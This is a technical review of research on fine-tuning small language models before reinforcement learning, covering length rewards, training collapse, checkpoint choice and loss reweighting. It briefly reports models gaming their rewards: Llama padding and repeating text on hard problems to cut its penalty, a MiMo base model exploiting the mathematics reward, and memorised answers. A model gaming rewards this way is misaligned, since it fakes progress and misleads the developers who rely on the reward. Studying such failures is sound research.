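Training went badly when Yeo and colleagues used a simpler reward. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B on QwQ's long chains of thought, then trained them with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no other reward. Each model had a context window of about 16,000 tokens, of which the response could use up to 14,336.

Both models wrote increasingly long responses until many reached the length limit, and their accuracy on MATH-500 fell, at some points in training to near zero. Response length varied more for Llama, the weaker model. The share of unfinished responses eventually levelled off below 100%, probably because a response that reaches the limit earns no reward. But this lack of reward discourages long responses only once many are already too long.

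SFT did not prevent the failure. It may have contributed by making responses long from the start, but the researchers didn't run the untuned models with the same reward and window, so the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

To control length, they introduced the cosine reward, which depends on both correctness and length. For a response of *L* tokens, with a limit of *L*max, it is

$$R(L) = r_{\text{end}} + \frac{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{end}}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

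The reward moves smoothly from *r*start for a very short response to *r*end for one close to the limit. In the main settings, it falls from 2 to 1 for correct answers and rises from −10 to 0 for wrong ones. A response that reaches the limit gets −10. With a limit of 14,336 tokens, this gives:

| Length in tokens | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
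| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 14,336 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Correct answers always receive a higher reward than wrong ones, and short correct answers receive the highest. Wrong answers are penalized less when they are long, which encourages the model to keep thinking when it is unsure. Writing more lowers the reward for a correct response by at most 1 point but can raise the reward for a wrong one by up to 10. A longer response therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 10/11, or about 91%, even if the extra text doesn't improve that chance.

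In tests on the fine-tuned Llama, this reward made response length and training accuracy much steadier, and accuracy also improved on other benchmarks. But when the reward was set higher for longer correct answers, length grew very rapidly.

The 91% threshold also points to a weakness. A model that can't solve a problem can reduce its penalty by padding its response. With enough training, Llama did this by repeating itself on hard problems. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, a sign that it was trying fewer new approaches.

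Yeo and colleagues therefore added a repetition penalty. If a run of 40 tokens has already appeared in the response, each token in the repeated run gets a penalty of 0.05. Earlier tokens are also penalized, but the penalty shrinks by 1% for each token further back, so a token 100 positions earlier receives about 37% of it and one 1,000 positions earlier receives almost none. Concentrating the penalty near the repetition helps the model learn more precisely what to avoid. Responses became shorter and accuracy improved.

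The reward for the answer needs to reach much earlier tokens. When it also shrank by 1% per token, RL lowered Llama's MATH-500 accuracy from 50.4% to 47.9%, and the model kept abandoning approaches before they could work. When the answer reward did not shrink and the repetition penalty shrank by only 0.1% per token, accuracy reached 58.0%.

Other training choices can also determine whether a run succeeds, with or without SFT. A window of 8,000 tokens gave better results than one of 4,000 or 16,000 for the same number of training samples. REINFORCE++, a simpler algorithm than PPO, was much less stable from a fine-tuned start, although the researchers had not tuned its settings carefully.

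### Comparisons with and without a cold start

Yeo and colleagues also compared RL from the base Qwen2.5-Math 7B model with RL after SFT on QwQ's long chains of thought. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math 7B | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 2.4 | 21.2 |
| RL only | 77.4 | 23.3 | 43.5 | 19.7 | 41.0 |
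| SFT only | 84.0 | 24.4 | 42.2 | 38.5 | 47.3 |
| SFT, then RL | 85.9 | 26.9 | 45.4 | 40.6 | 49.7 |

SFT followed by RL finished 8.7 points ahead of RL alone. About 60% of that lead came from the broad questions in MMLU-Pro. Most of the advantage was present before RL began. RL added only 2.4 points after SFT, compared with 19.8 when it started from the base model.

The two RL runs differed in more than their starting points. The run from the base model used a simpler reward and limited responses to about 3,000 tokens, while the run after SFT used the cosine reward and a limit of 14,336 tokens. The researchers also sampled answers differently when testing the two models.

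Training collapsed when the researchers used the simple reward after SFT. This is the most telling result about steadiness, but they left it out of the table. The run from the base model improved steadily, and its responses never became longer than they were at the start. Its short length limit left less room for responses to grow out of control, so the comparison doesn't prove that the base model was a steadier start, but it offers little evidence that the SFT model was.

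Xiaomi made a closer comparison with MiMo-7B. The company used about 130,000 mathematics and programming problems for RL and allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens. One run started from the base model and the other from a version fine-tuned on about 500,000 examples. *MiMo* gives these results, in percent:

| Benchmark | Base | SFT only | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 32.9 | 58.7 | 56.4 | 68.2 |
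| AIME 2025 | 24.3 | 44.3 | 46.3 | 55.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.9 | 52.3 | 49.1 | 57.8 |

RL again raised the base model's scores by more, but the fine-tuned model finished with higher scores. Its training also looked steadier in the late stages. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500, it improved consistently in both mathematics and programming, while the base model kept improving at programming but its mathematics scores fluctuated and declined.

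Xiaomi attributes the decline to the base model exploiting the mathematics reward, which is harder when a program has to pass tests. SFT may have made the model less likely to exploit the reward, but better problems would address the cause more directly. Xiaomi had also used a fine-tuned version of MiMo-7B to remove easy problems, so the remaining ones may have suited the fine-tuned start better. A light version of SFT, meant only to teach the answer format, started RL ahead of the base model but fell behind it after 500 steps.

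Xiaomi made RL more stable for a later version of its model by changing the algorithm. With the ordinary version of GRPO, the model stopped improving early, so the developers switched to RL in which every update uses responses from the current model. *MiMo* describes this as "remarkably stable". The developers then raised the length limit in stages from about 32,000 to 48,000 tokens, and the model reached 80.1% on AIME 2024. The new algorithm doesn't account for all of the gain, because this version also had SFT on far more data.

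The strongest evidence that a cold start prevents collapse comes from *InftyThink+*. Its main method trains a model to reason in rounds and summarise its progress after each one, but an appendix tests ordinary RL, without rounds, both with and without SFT first. Training used GRPO with 128 questions per step and eight rollouts per question.

With a cold start, reward rose steadily and entropy stayed low. Without one, reward and test accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply after the middle of training, and entropy surged near the end. A second run without a cold start failed the same way. This surge in entropy is the opposite of the entropy collapse that *DAPO* describes.

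The appendix doesn't specify which model the comparison started from. The paper's main experiments use DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, which had already undergone SFT on R1's solutions. If this comparison used it too, the collapsed runs lacked only a further round of SFT, and they provide little evidence about RL from a base model.

Other results in the paper show that a cold start isn't enough to keep training stable. The main method can include a reward for finishing in fewer rounds. When this reward fell too steeply with each extra round, accuracy dropped sharply late in training despite the cold start. The researchers also faced a problem unrelated to SFT. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can give the same token slightly different probabilities, and in long responses these differences can destabilise training. The researchers ignored tokens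 for which the difference was too large.

### When the reward curve looks healthy

A smooth rise in training reward can also hide a failure. Rahman and colleagues trained models on only eight mathematics problems and recorded when the reward first reached 99% of its maximum. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct took 55 steps and had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 by then. Qwen2.5 1.5B took 170 steps and had gained 32.1 points, and Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B took 302 steps and had gained 29.7.

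Llama had learned the eight problems faster than Qwen but improved less on new ones. The reasoning behind its correct answers often didn't support them, as judged by a language model, which suggests that Llama had partly memorised the answers. Its responses were also more varied than Qwen's, so variety alone didn't show that it was learning well.

To see whether SFT could help, Rahman and colleagues prepared Llama 3.2 3B for RL in four ways. They took the base model and a version with another 52 billion tokens of mathematical pretraining, and fine-tuned each on 43,500 problems with either full reasoning or only the final solutions. They then ran RL in three deliberately difficult settings. The first used only eight problems, the second had wrong answers marked as correct for 70% of the problems, and the third rewarded whichever answer was most common among the rollouts.

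SFT with full reasoning worked much better than SFT on solutions alone. Reward rose more slowly, accuracy on new problems rose with it, and the reasoning supported the answers more often, according to the judge. The extra pretraining strengthened the effect, and the model with both did best in all three settings. Without the extra pretraining, SFT with full reasoning brought modest gains in two settings and no meaningful gain in the third, where most of the marked answers were wrong.

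Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the standard chat version, didn't improve in any of these tests. That partly conflicts with its 10.8-point gain in the earlier experiment with eight problems, so its result may depend on details such as the response limit, which was longer in the later tests.

The study didn't apply RL to an untuned Llama base model, because Llama base models don't reliably use the required answer format, so it compares different kinds of SFT rather than SFT with no SFT. It shows that SFT on reasoning can make a small model's training reward a better sign of real progress, which is valuable even if the reward curve looks no smoother.

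### Higher accuracy is not the same as steadier training

Several of these results show a benefit from SFT but don't show that it makes RL steadier. A fine-tuned model usually starts RL with higher accuracy, so it can finish higher even if RL adds less and fluctuates just as much. In the clearest example, Yeo and colleagues' work on Qwen2.5-Math, the fine-tuned start gave the best final score, but only with a reward designed to prevent the collapse that the simple reward had caused. Gandhi's group showed that SFT can get a stalled model to improve, which is different from preventing collapse.

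*MiMo* and *InftyThink+* come closer to measuring steadiness because they report how reinforcement learning went both with and without fine-tuning first. Both favour a fine-tuned start, but they describe different failures, and neither estimates how often small models collapse in general.

Another weakness is the small number of training runs. Testing a trained model many times makes its score more precise, but doesn't show whether a second training run would succeed. Yeo and colleagues tested their models with at least four random seeds, but they don't report repeating the training. *MiMo* averages AIME scores over 32 passes but reports one training run from each start. In the study of weak supervision, the error bands on the main training curves show variation between sampled answers, not between training runs. *InftyThink+* is the exception, with two runs of ordinary RL without a cold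 start and three of its main method.

Training runs can diverge even with identical settings and seeds. *InftyThink+* explains that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of parallel calculations, and these differences can build up over a long run. Suppose one run in three collapses regardless of the starting point. In a study with one run from each start, there would be a 22% chance that the base model collapses and the fine-tuned model succeeds, even though SFT made no difference.

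Three runs from each start would be much more informative. If three of the six collapsed, all three would be runs without SFT only one time in 20 by chance. Both starts would need the same reward, length limit and problems, and the researchers would have to report every run that collapsed.

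## How much fine-tuning, and on what data, before it harms later reinforcement learning

SFT on long reasoning can make a small model less accurate, and RL doesn't always restore the lost accuracy. Experiments have led to advice to fine-tune on far more examples than the few thousand DeepSeek used for R1's cold start, and also to stop SFT before accuracy peaks. These recommendations can both be right, because new examples affect a model differently from repeated ones.

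### Losing accuracy after a few thousand long examples

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used training sets of 8,000 to about 220,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems, all written by R1. They averaged accuracy over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, a contest easier than AIME.

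After SFT on 8,000 examples, accuracy fell in all three model families and responses became much longer. Gemma 3 1B kept only about a quarter of its earlier accuracy, and even Qwen2.5 14B fell from 50% to 45%. Accuracy recovered with more examples, and larger models needed fewer examples to recover. The 14B model was well above its starting level with 16,000 examples, and the 1.5B model was slightly above it with 32,000. Two of the smallest models never fully recovered, even with all 220,000 examples. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 11%, compared with 14% before SFT, and Gemma 3 1B scored 15%, compared with 24%.

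Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to accumulated errors. A few thousand examples are enough to teach a model the outward style of long reasoning. In the Qwen models, the share of responses containing reflection rose from below 5% to about 75% after 8,000 examples. In the 1.5B and 3B models, reflective responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest. A longer response has more steps that can go wrong. If each step is correct 99% of the time and the model never catches a mistake, a 10-step solution is right about 90% of the time and a 60-step solution about 55%.

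A simpler test of this used 400 arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations each. All intermediate results were whole numbers, so the task required only careful calculation, without the other difficulties of contest mathematics. After SFT on 8,000 examples, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell by 30% and its average response grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens. Accuracy gradually recovered with more examples. Most of the models followed this pattern; the exceptions were two small Llama models that got fewer than 20% of the expressions right before SFT.

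One of the expressions was (14 × 21 × 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) − 11 + 59 + 71 + 60. The original 3B Qwen model reached the correct answer, 11,440, in a few lines. After SFT on 8,000 examples, the model wrote that 11,250 + 50 is 11,290. It then rechecked its work several times, repeated the error, and answered 11,430 after more than 5,000 tokens. The version trained on 64,000 examples also rechecked its work at length, but reached the correct answer.

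This example only partly fits the explanation, because the model failed to catch a simple mistake, and that poor checking mattered as much as the number of steps. In the arithmetic test, length and errors rise together, but SFT may also have made the model worse at each calculation. Comparing short and long responses by the same model to the same expressions would separate these effects better.

The training settings raise another doubt, because the runs differed in more than the number of examples. The last two columns below follow from the settings Luo and colleagues report.

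| Distinct examples | Passes | Examples per update | Examples seen, with repeats | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4 | 8 | 32,000 | 4,000 |
| 32,000 | 4 | 32 | 128,000 | 4,000 |
| 128,000 | 3 | 128 | 384,000 | 3,000 |
| 220,000 | 2 | 128 | 440,000 | about 3,400 |

Every run used the same learning rate and made a similar number of updates, but each update in the smallest run averaged over only 8 examples, which makes its direction less reliable. Some of the damage may come from these noisy updates rather than from a shortage of examples.

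Noisy updates are unlikely to be the only cause of the dip. Phi-4-Mini also got worse after SFT on about 1,000 long examples. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found a similar dip and recovery when they fine-tuned a 12B Mistral model on the shortest solutions in a large collection. They saw this even with 128 examples per update and a learning rate only a fifth as high.

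### What reinforcement learning can repair

Luo and colleagues then applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, using about 8,000 problems from MATH and eight rollouts per problem. At each size, they compared three starting points: the instruction-tuned model as Alibaba released it, the version fine-tuned on 8,000 long examples, and the version fine-tuned on 128,000.

Models fine-tuned on 8,000 examples before RL did worst at every size. Throughout RL, they were less accurate than models without added SFT and gave longer responses. Models fine-tuned on 128,000 examples improved faster than both other groups and finished well ahead. The 0.5B result is the most surprising because SFT on 128,000 examples had left the model less accurate than the original. RL soon closed the gap and brought it to 13% above the version without added SFT.

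The size of the fine-tuned models' advantage depends partly on the models they were compared with. These were released models that gained little from RL, and no RL run started from a base model. RL training also capped rollouts at 8,192 tokens, which may have hurt the models fine-tuned on 8,000 examples more than the others because their responses were longer.

*THINC* (2026) reports a similar recovery in a 4B model. SFT lowered its accuracy from 62.9% to 48.1%, and RL then raised it to 78.0%. So a lower score after SFT isn't enough reason to reject a model. The 0.5B Qwen model scored below its original version after SFT on either 8,000 or 128,000 examples, but only one of the two fine-tuned versions was a good starting point for RL.

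### Why the best score after fine-tuning can mislead

The opposite mistake is to start RL from whichever fine-tuned model scores highest. Many developers do this, partly because separate teams often handle SFT and RL. Kang and colleagues tested the practice on Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3-4B-Base. They varied the number and choice of fine-tuning examples and the number of passes over them, then trained the resulting models with GRPO. The experiments took more than a million GPU hours.

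In one set of Llama runs, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL. Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how much they can learn from RL. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving each training question, while model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. Both average 50% accuracy, but GRPO can learn only from groups of rollouts that contain both correct and wrong answers. With eight rollouts per question, more than 99% of A's groups and none of B's meet that condition.

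Repeated passes over the same examples can move a model toward B. The Mistral model's accuracy after SFT kept rising for four passes, but its accuracy after RL stopped improving after two. More passes lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy after RL, although each fine-tuned version scored far above the base model before RL. Adding new examples instead of repeating old ones left Qwen's accuracy after RL about the same.

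Some repetition is useful. In most of these experiments, two passes over half of the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. In one set of Llama runs, however, models trained on fewer, repeated examples scored about 5% higher on MATH-500 after SFT than models trained on new ones, but about 6% lower after RL. Some of those runs also used a higher learning rate, so repetition may not be the only cause.

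*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu) found a more extreme case in programming. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 3B for 1 to 5.8 passes over the data, then applied GRPO to each version with three random seeds. The best pass@10 reached during RL fell steadily from 80.6% for the least-trained version to 48.1% for the most-trained one. Versions with higher accuracy before RL tended to finish lower. In a 6.7B DeepSeek model, RL narrowed the differences between versions without reversing their order.

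Their explanation starts from how much rewards vary within a group. If a model solves a question with probability *p* and GRPO samples *g* rollouts, the expected variance of the rewards is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

With eight rollouts, this is about 0.22 when *p* is 0.5 and less than 0.01 when *p* is 0.01. Like model B, a model whose responses have lost variety tends to get a question either right every time or wrong every time.

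### Better predictors than accuracy

Kang and colleagues propose two measurements for choosing among fine-tuned models. One is held-out loss, the SFT loss on worked solutions the model didn't train on. When a model trains for too many passes over the same examples, this loss starts to rise even while benchmark accuracy is still improving. The other is pass@64, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts, which is a rough guide to how many problems give RL a correct answer to reinforce.

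The table shows how well each measurement predicted the models' ranking after RL. A rank correlation of 1 means the measurement predicted the ranking perfectly, and 0 means it had no predictive value.

| Models compared | Accuracy after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, different amounts and passes | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B, different amounts and passes | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
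| Llama 3 8B, different choices of examples | 0.69 | not usable | 0.94 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B, different choices of examples | 0.70 | not usable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't be used to compare models trained on different datasets, because a model's loss is lower on unseen solutions that resemble its training data. Pass@64 doesn't have this problem but takes more computation. Kang and colleagues sampled 256 responses per question to estimate it. That is still much less computation than running RL, since one of their RL runs could occupy eight GPUs for five days.

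Accuracy after SFT is still a useful guide to performance after RL in these results, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8. It becomes a poor guide mainly when developers raise it by repeating data or using easy examples. Each row rests on only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models. Kang and colleagues ran RL at least four times for each recipe but reported the best result, so their figures show what a recipe can reach more than what a developer should expect from a single run. They left Qwen3 out of these comparisons because its versions had such similar final results.

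Other researchers are less confident in pass@k. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, compared many versions of the SFT loss on logic puzzles and found that pass@k at large *k* didn't always predict how they would rank after RL. Accuracy before RL could also mislead. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version with the best accuracy before RL ranked last after it. That version trained the model only on tokens to which it already assigned high probability. Aphale and Liu recommend measuring entropy before RL because they found that it predicted failure better than pass@k did.

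### Which examples prepare a model for reinforcement learning

Training on short solutions can make accuracy during SFT a misleading guide to accuracy after RL. When Kang and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral on the shortest solutions in a collection, accuracy rose faster during SFT than with a random selection but ended significantly lower after RL. Short solutions are closer to what these models already write, so the models learn them easily but learn less from them. This complicates the advice to choose the teacher responses that a student already finds most probable. Such responses do less damage, but they may leave out the habits the student lacks.

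For Qwen3-4B-Base, the best result in the study came from SFT on a mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest solutions. Training on the longest solutions alone also helped. Most of the other selections left the model worse after RL than if it had skipped SFT, even though they had all greatly improved its accuracy before RL.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng and colleagues), as cited by Luo and colleagues, similarly found that SFT on short worked solutions could limit what later RL achieved. This agrees with the results on Llama 3.1 8B, where RL added almost nothing after SFT on short chains. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) reports that SFT followed by RL performed worse than RL alone in video reasoning. If a model can already make progress without SFT, training it on weak examples first may leave it worse off.

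Examples that lower accuracy after SFT can still lead to a better final result. Kang and colleagues cite work by Cen and colleagues in which this happened with examples written to encourage exploration.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, takes the more traditional view that models that score higher after fine-tuning also score higher after RL. Kang and colleagues trained their Mistral and Qwen models on the SFT data published with that report, so the data alone can't explain the disagreement. How a model reached its score probably matters more. Training on varied new problems gives RL a better starting point, while an eighth pass over old ones may not, even if it produces a similar score. Correlations in Kang and colleagues' own results also support NVIDIA's view as a general tendency.

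How a model is prepared before RL sometimes has little effect on its final score. Shen (2026), in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, prepared a 7B Qwen vision-language model in three different ways. After RL, all three versions scored between 53% and 54% on geometry problems like those in training. The study used little data, but it suggests that differences in entropy or accuracy before RL may not last.

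### Stopping when responses are most varied

If extra passes over the SFT data reduce the variety of outputs that RL needs, a developer can stop SFT earlier. Two papers support this. *Light-IF* (2025) reports that SFT lowers entropy even on text the model hasn't trained on, and that this hurts later RL. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problem peaks early in SFT and then declines.

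Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, turned the idea into a rule for choosing a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. They found that a model can drift too far from its starting point even before ordinary overfitting sets in. The rule works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on the cold-start examples and save checkpoints along the way.
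2. Sample responses from each checkpoint.
3. Measure how varied the responses are, using entropy and self-BLEU. Self-BLEU measures how many phrases a model's responses share with one another, so a lower value means more variety.
4. Start RL from the checkpoint with the greatest variety, even if a later one is more accurate.

The variety of a model's responses can rise before it falls during fine-tuning, because the model learns new ways of reasoning while keeping its old ones. With more training, the new patterns replace the old ones and responses become similar.

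Choosing one checkpoint stops training on everything at once, although the model may have learned some parts of the examples well and others hardly at all. Adaptive Early-Stop Loss (AESL), from the same paper, applies the idea inside each example. According to *Why the Best SFT Checkpoint May Hurt RL Performance*, a summary by Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, it makes two adjustments to the SFT loss:

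1. If the model already gives a token a high probability, AESL reduces that token's weight, so training doesn't push the probability closer to 1.
2. If the model has been confident about the preceding part of the solution, AESL also relaxes the loss on the tokens that follow, which leaves the model freer to continue in its own way.

In experiments on two 7B Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B, stopping SFT when variety peaked gave better results after RL than choosing the most accurate checkpoint. AESL improved the results further and also outperformed RL without SFT.

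Varied responses are useful only if some of them reach correct answers. A model that rarely answers correctly can also have high entropy, and the Llama model that Rahman and colleagues trained on eight problems wrote more varied responses than Qwen but learned less. A developer who stops fine-tuning at peak entropy should therefore check that the model still solves a reasonable share of the training questions.

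Other methods continue SFT but change its loss to preserve variety. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) adds a reward for entropy at selected tokens. Compared with ordinary SFT, this raised the average score after RL on eight mathematics benchmarks by 2.06 points for a 3B Llama model and 1.20 points for a 7B Qwen model. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports higher entropy throughout RL and a better final result for a 7B model and an 8B model.

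### Weighting examples by what the learner would write

Early stopping limits how much a model learns from its examples, while Zhang and colleagues change which parts of the examples it learns from. A teacher's solution may open with a step the model might take, but continue in a way the model would almost never write. Ordinary SFT makes that opening more likely. During RL, the model then takes the same opening step, continues in its own way and may well fail.

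Their method, PEAR (Policy Evaluation–inspired Algorithm for Offline Learning Loss Reweighting), gives such openings less weight:

1. A teacher writes solutions, and a program keeps the correct ones. For the logic puzzles, Qwen3-8B supplied about 100,000.
2. For each token in a solution, the algorithm divides the learner's probability by the teacher's. Call this ratio Δ.
3. It gives the *t*-th token a weight based on the ratios of all the tokens after it:

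$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \Delta_j$$

4. It multiplies the token's ordinary SFT loss by this weight and updates the model.
5. RL starts from the resulting model and needs no changes.

*T* is the length of the solution, and γ is a discount of 0.999 that stabilizes very long products. Suppose two tokens remain. The teacher assigned them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the learner assigns them 0.3 and 0.2. The learner-to-teacher ratios are 1/3 and 1/4, so the current token counts about a twelfth as much as it would if both models assigned the same probabilities.

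Over thousands of tokens, these products would become enormous or shrink to almost zero, so Zhang and colleagues keep each ratio between about 0.92 and 1.35 and also limit the final weight. The two unlikely tokens in the example then reduce the weight only to about 0.85. Reducing the weight below 0.1 takes about 30 such tokens, so PEAR responds more to long stretches the learner wouldn't write than to a single unusual word.

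The table shows accuracy, in percent, in a test where RL used a different collection of logic games from the one used for SFT.

| Qwen3 base model | RL only | SFT, then RL | PEAR, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13.1 |
| 1.7B | 2.8 | 13.1 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 8.0 | 49.5 | 59.8 |
| 8B | 15.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

Ordinary SFT was much better than no SFT on these games, presumably because the base models rarely solved them. PEAR added a further 5 to 10 points at three of the model sizes and 25 points at 1.7B. The 25-point gain is so much larger than the others that it may be partly due to chance.

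On mathematics, PEAR raised average accuracy after RL by 4 to 6 points for three of four models. For the fourth, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, average accuracy was 39% with PEAR and 14% with ordinary SFT. This difference is stronger evidence of the harm of unsuitable SFT than of the benefit of PEAR. On AIME 2024, the model scored 1% after ordinary SFT and RL, and 14% with PEAR, but DeepSeek had reported 28.9% for the same model before this SFT and RL. Different test settings may explain part of that gap. Still, fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B's solutions seems to have badly disrupted a model that had learned to reason from R1's solutions, and PEAR seems to have limited the damage.

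Zhang and colleagues also tried weighting each token by its own ratio, ignoring the rest of the solution. For three of the four Qwen3 models, this gave lower mathematics scores after RL than ordinary SFT. This supports their argument that the learner's likely continuation matters more than how likely it is to produce a single token.

PEAR needs the teacher's probabilities, but if the teacher doesn't provide them, another open-weight model's probabilities can be used instead. In a test on logic puzzles, Qwen3-32B's probabilities worked about as well as the true teacher's. PEAR can also train the model away from wrong solutions, and replacing half of the correct solutions with wrong ones for this purpose improved results further.

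A simpler method, *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026), gives more weight to tokens that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns high probability, or keeps only those that rank high in its predictions. Taking the token weights from the model being trained can backfire, because tokens that are already likely get more training and become even more likely. DFT, which does this, brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 36.4% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 23.2% for ordinary SFT. After RL, however, DFT scored 39.6% and ordinary SFT 42.7%. The better version of PriFT scored 39.2% before RL and 47.7% after.

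*Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* traces most of the loss of earlier knowledge in SFT to tokens that had low probability under the base model. But ignoring those tokens could also remove some of what a cold start has to teach, because the word that begins a check or a change of approach may be just as unlikely in a model that never backtracks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may work less well on tasks where the starting model has little prior knowledge.

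### More examples, fewer passes

The advice to use more data is mostly about the number of distinct examples, while the advice to stop early is mostly about how many times the model sees each one. A developer can use the same SFT compute on 100,000 examples seen once or 12,500 seen eight times. Luo and colleagues had great success starting from 128,000 examples, with only three passes. The clearest harm that Kang and colleagues found came from additional passes over the same examples. Two or three passes over a large and varied collection would follow both pieces of advice. DeepSeek used two or three for its cold start, and one to three worked best in the biological experiments by Fesser and colleagues.

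Distance from the starting model is harder to account for. *RL's Razor* links it to forgetting, and the early-stopping methods try to keep it small, but a model that has never reasoned at length has to change a great deal to learn how. If SFT stops partway, the model may write long answers and say "wait" without being able to check its work, like the 3B model that kept repeating the same addition mistake. Such a model benefits more from moving further, with enough varied examples, than from staying close to where it started. A model that already checks and backtracks has less to gain from the same change and is at more risk of harm, which may be why Qwen3-4B-Base gained so little from most of its SFT.

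Larger models need fewer examples to recover from the initial drop in performance. Qwen2.5 14B needed no more than 16,000, while the 0.5B model needed 128,000 and then RL to end up ahead. The evidence for stopping SFT at peak variety comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At that size, it is reasonable to try a short cold start and compare several checkpoints by pass@k and entropy. At 1B, a few thousand long examples seem more likely to hurt than help, and the choice is closer to either large-scale distillation or no long-reasoning SFT at all.

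These studies leave many combinations untested. Luo and colleagues ran RL after SFT on only two dataset sizes, 8,000 and 128,000 examples, and only on instruction-tuned models of up to 3B. They didn't try a single pass over 8,000 examples with large batches, which would show whether repetition and noisy updates caused part of the harm. They also didn't try eight passes over 128,000 examples, which would show whether a large dataset protects against overtraining. None of the studies has tried the peak-variety rule on Luo and colleagues' smallest models, where variety might peak just when accuracy is lowest, as the model mixes its old short solutions with poor imitations of long ones. PEAR's experiments used about 100,000 examples in one pass, so they don't show whether reweighting could make a set of 8,000 safe.

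A single experiment could cover much of this by fine-tuning models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 examples, for one, two and eight passes. It would keep the batch size fixed and measure how far each model moves from its start. Running RL three times from each of the 27 resulting models would take 81 runs. Luo and colleagues used about 5,000 GPU hours on RL for nine combinations of model and starting point. At that rate, the 81 runs would take about 45,000 GPU hours, less than a twentieth of what Kang and colleagues used.
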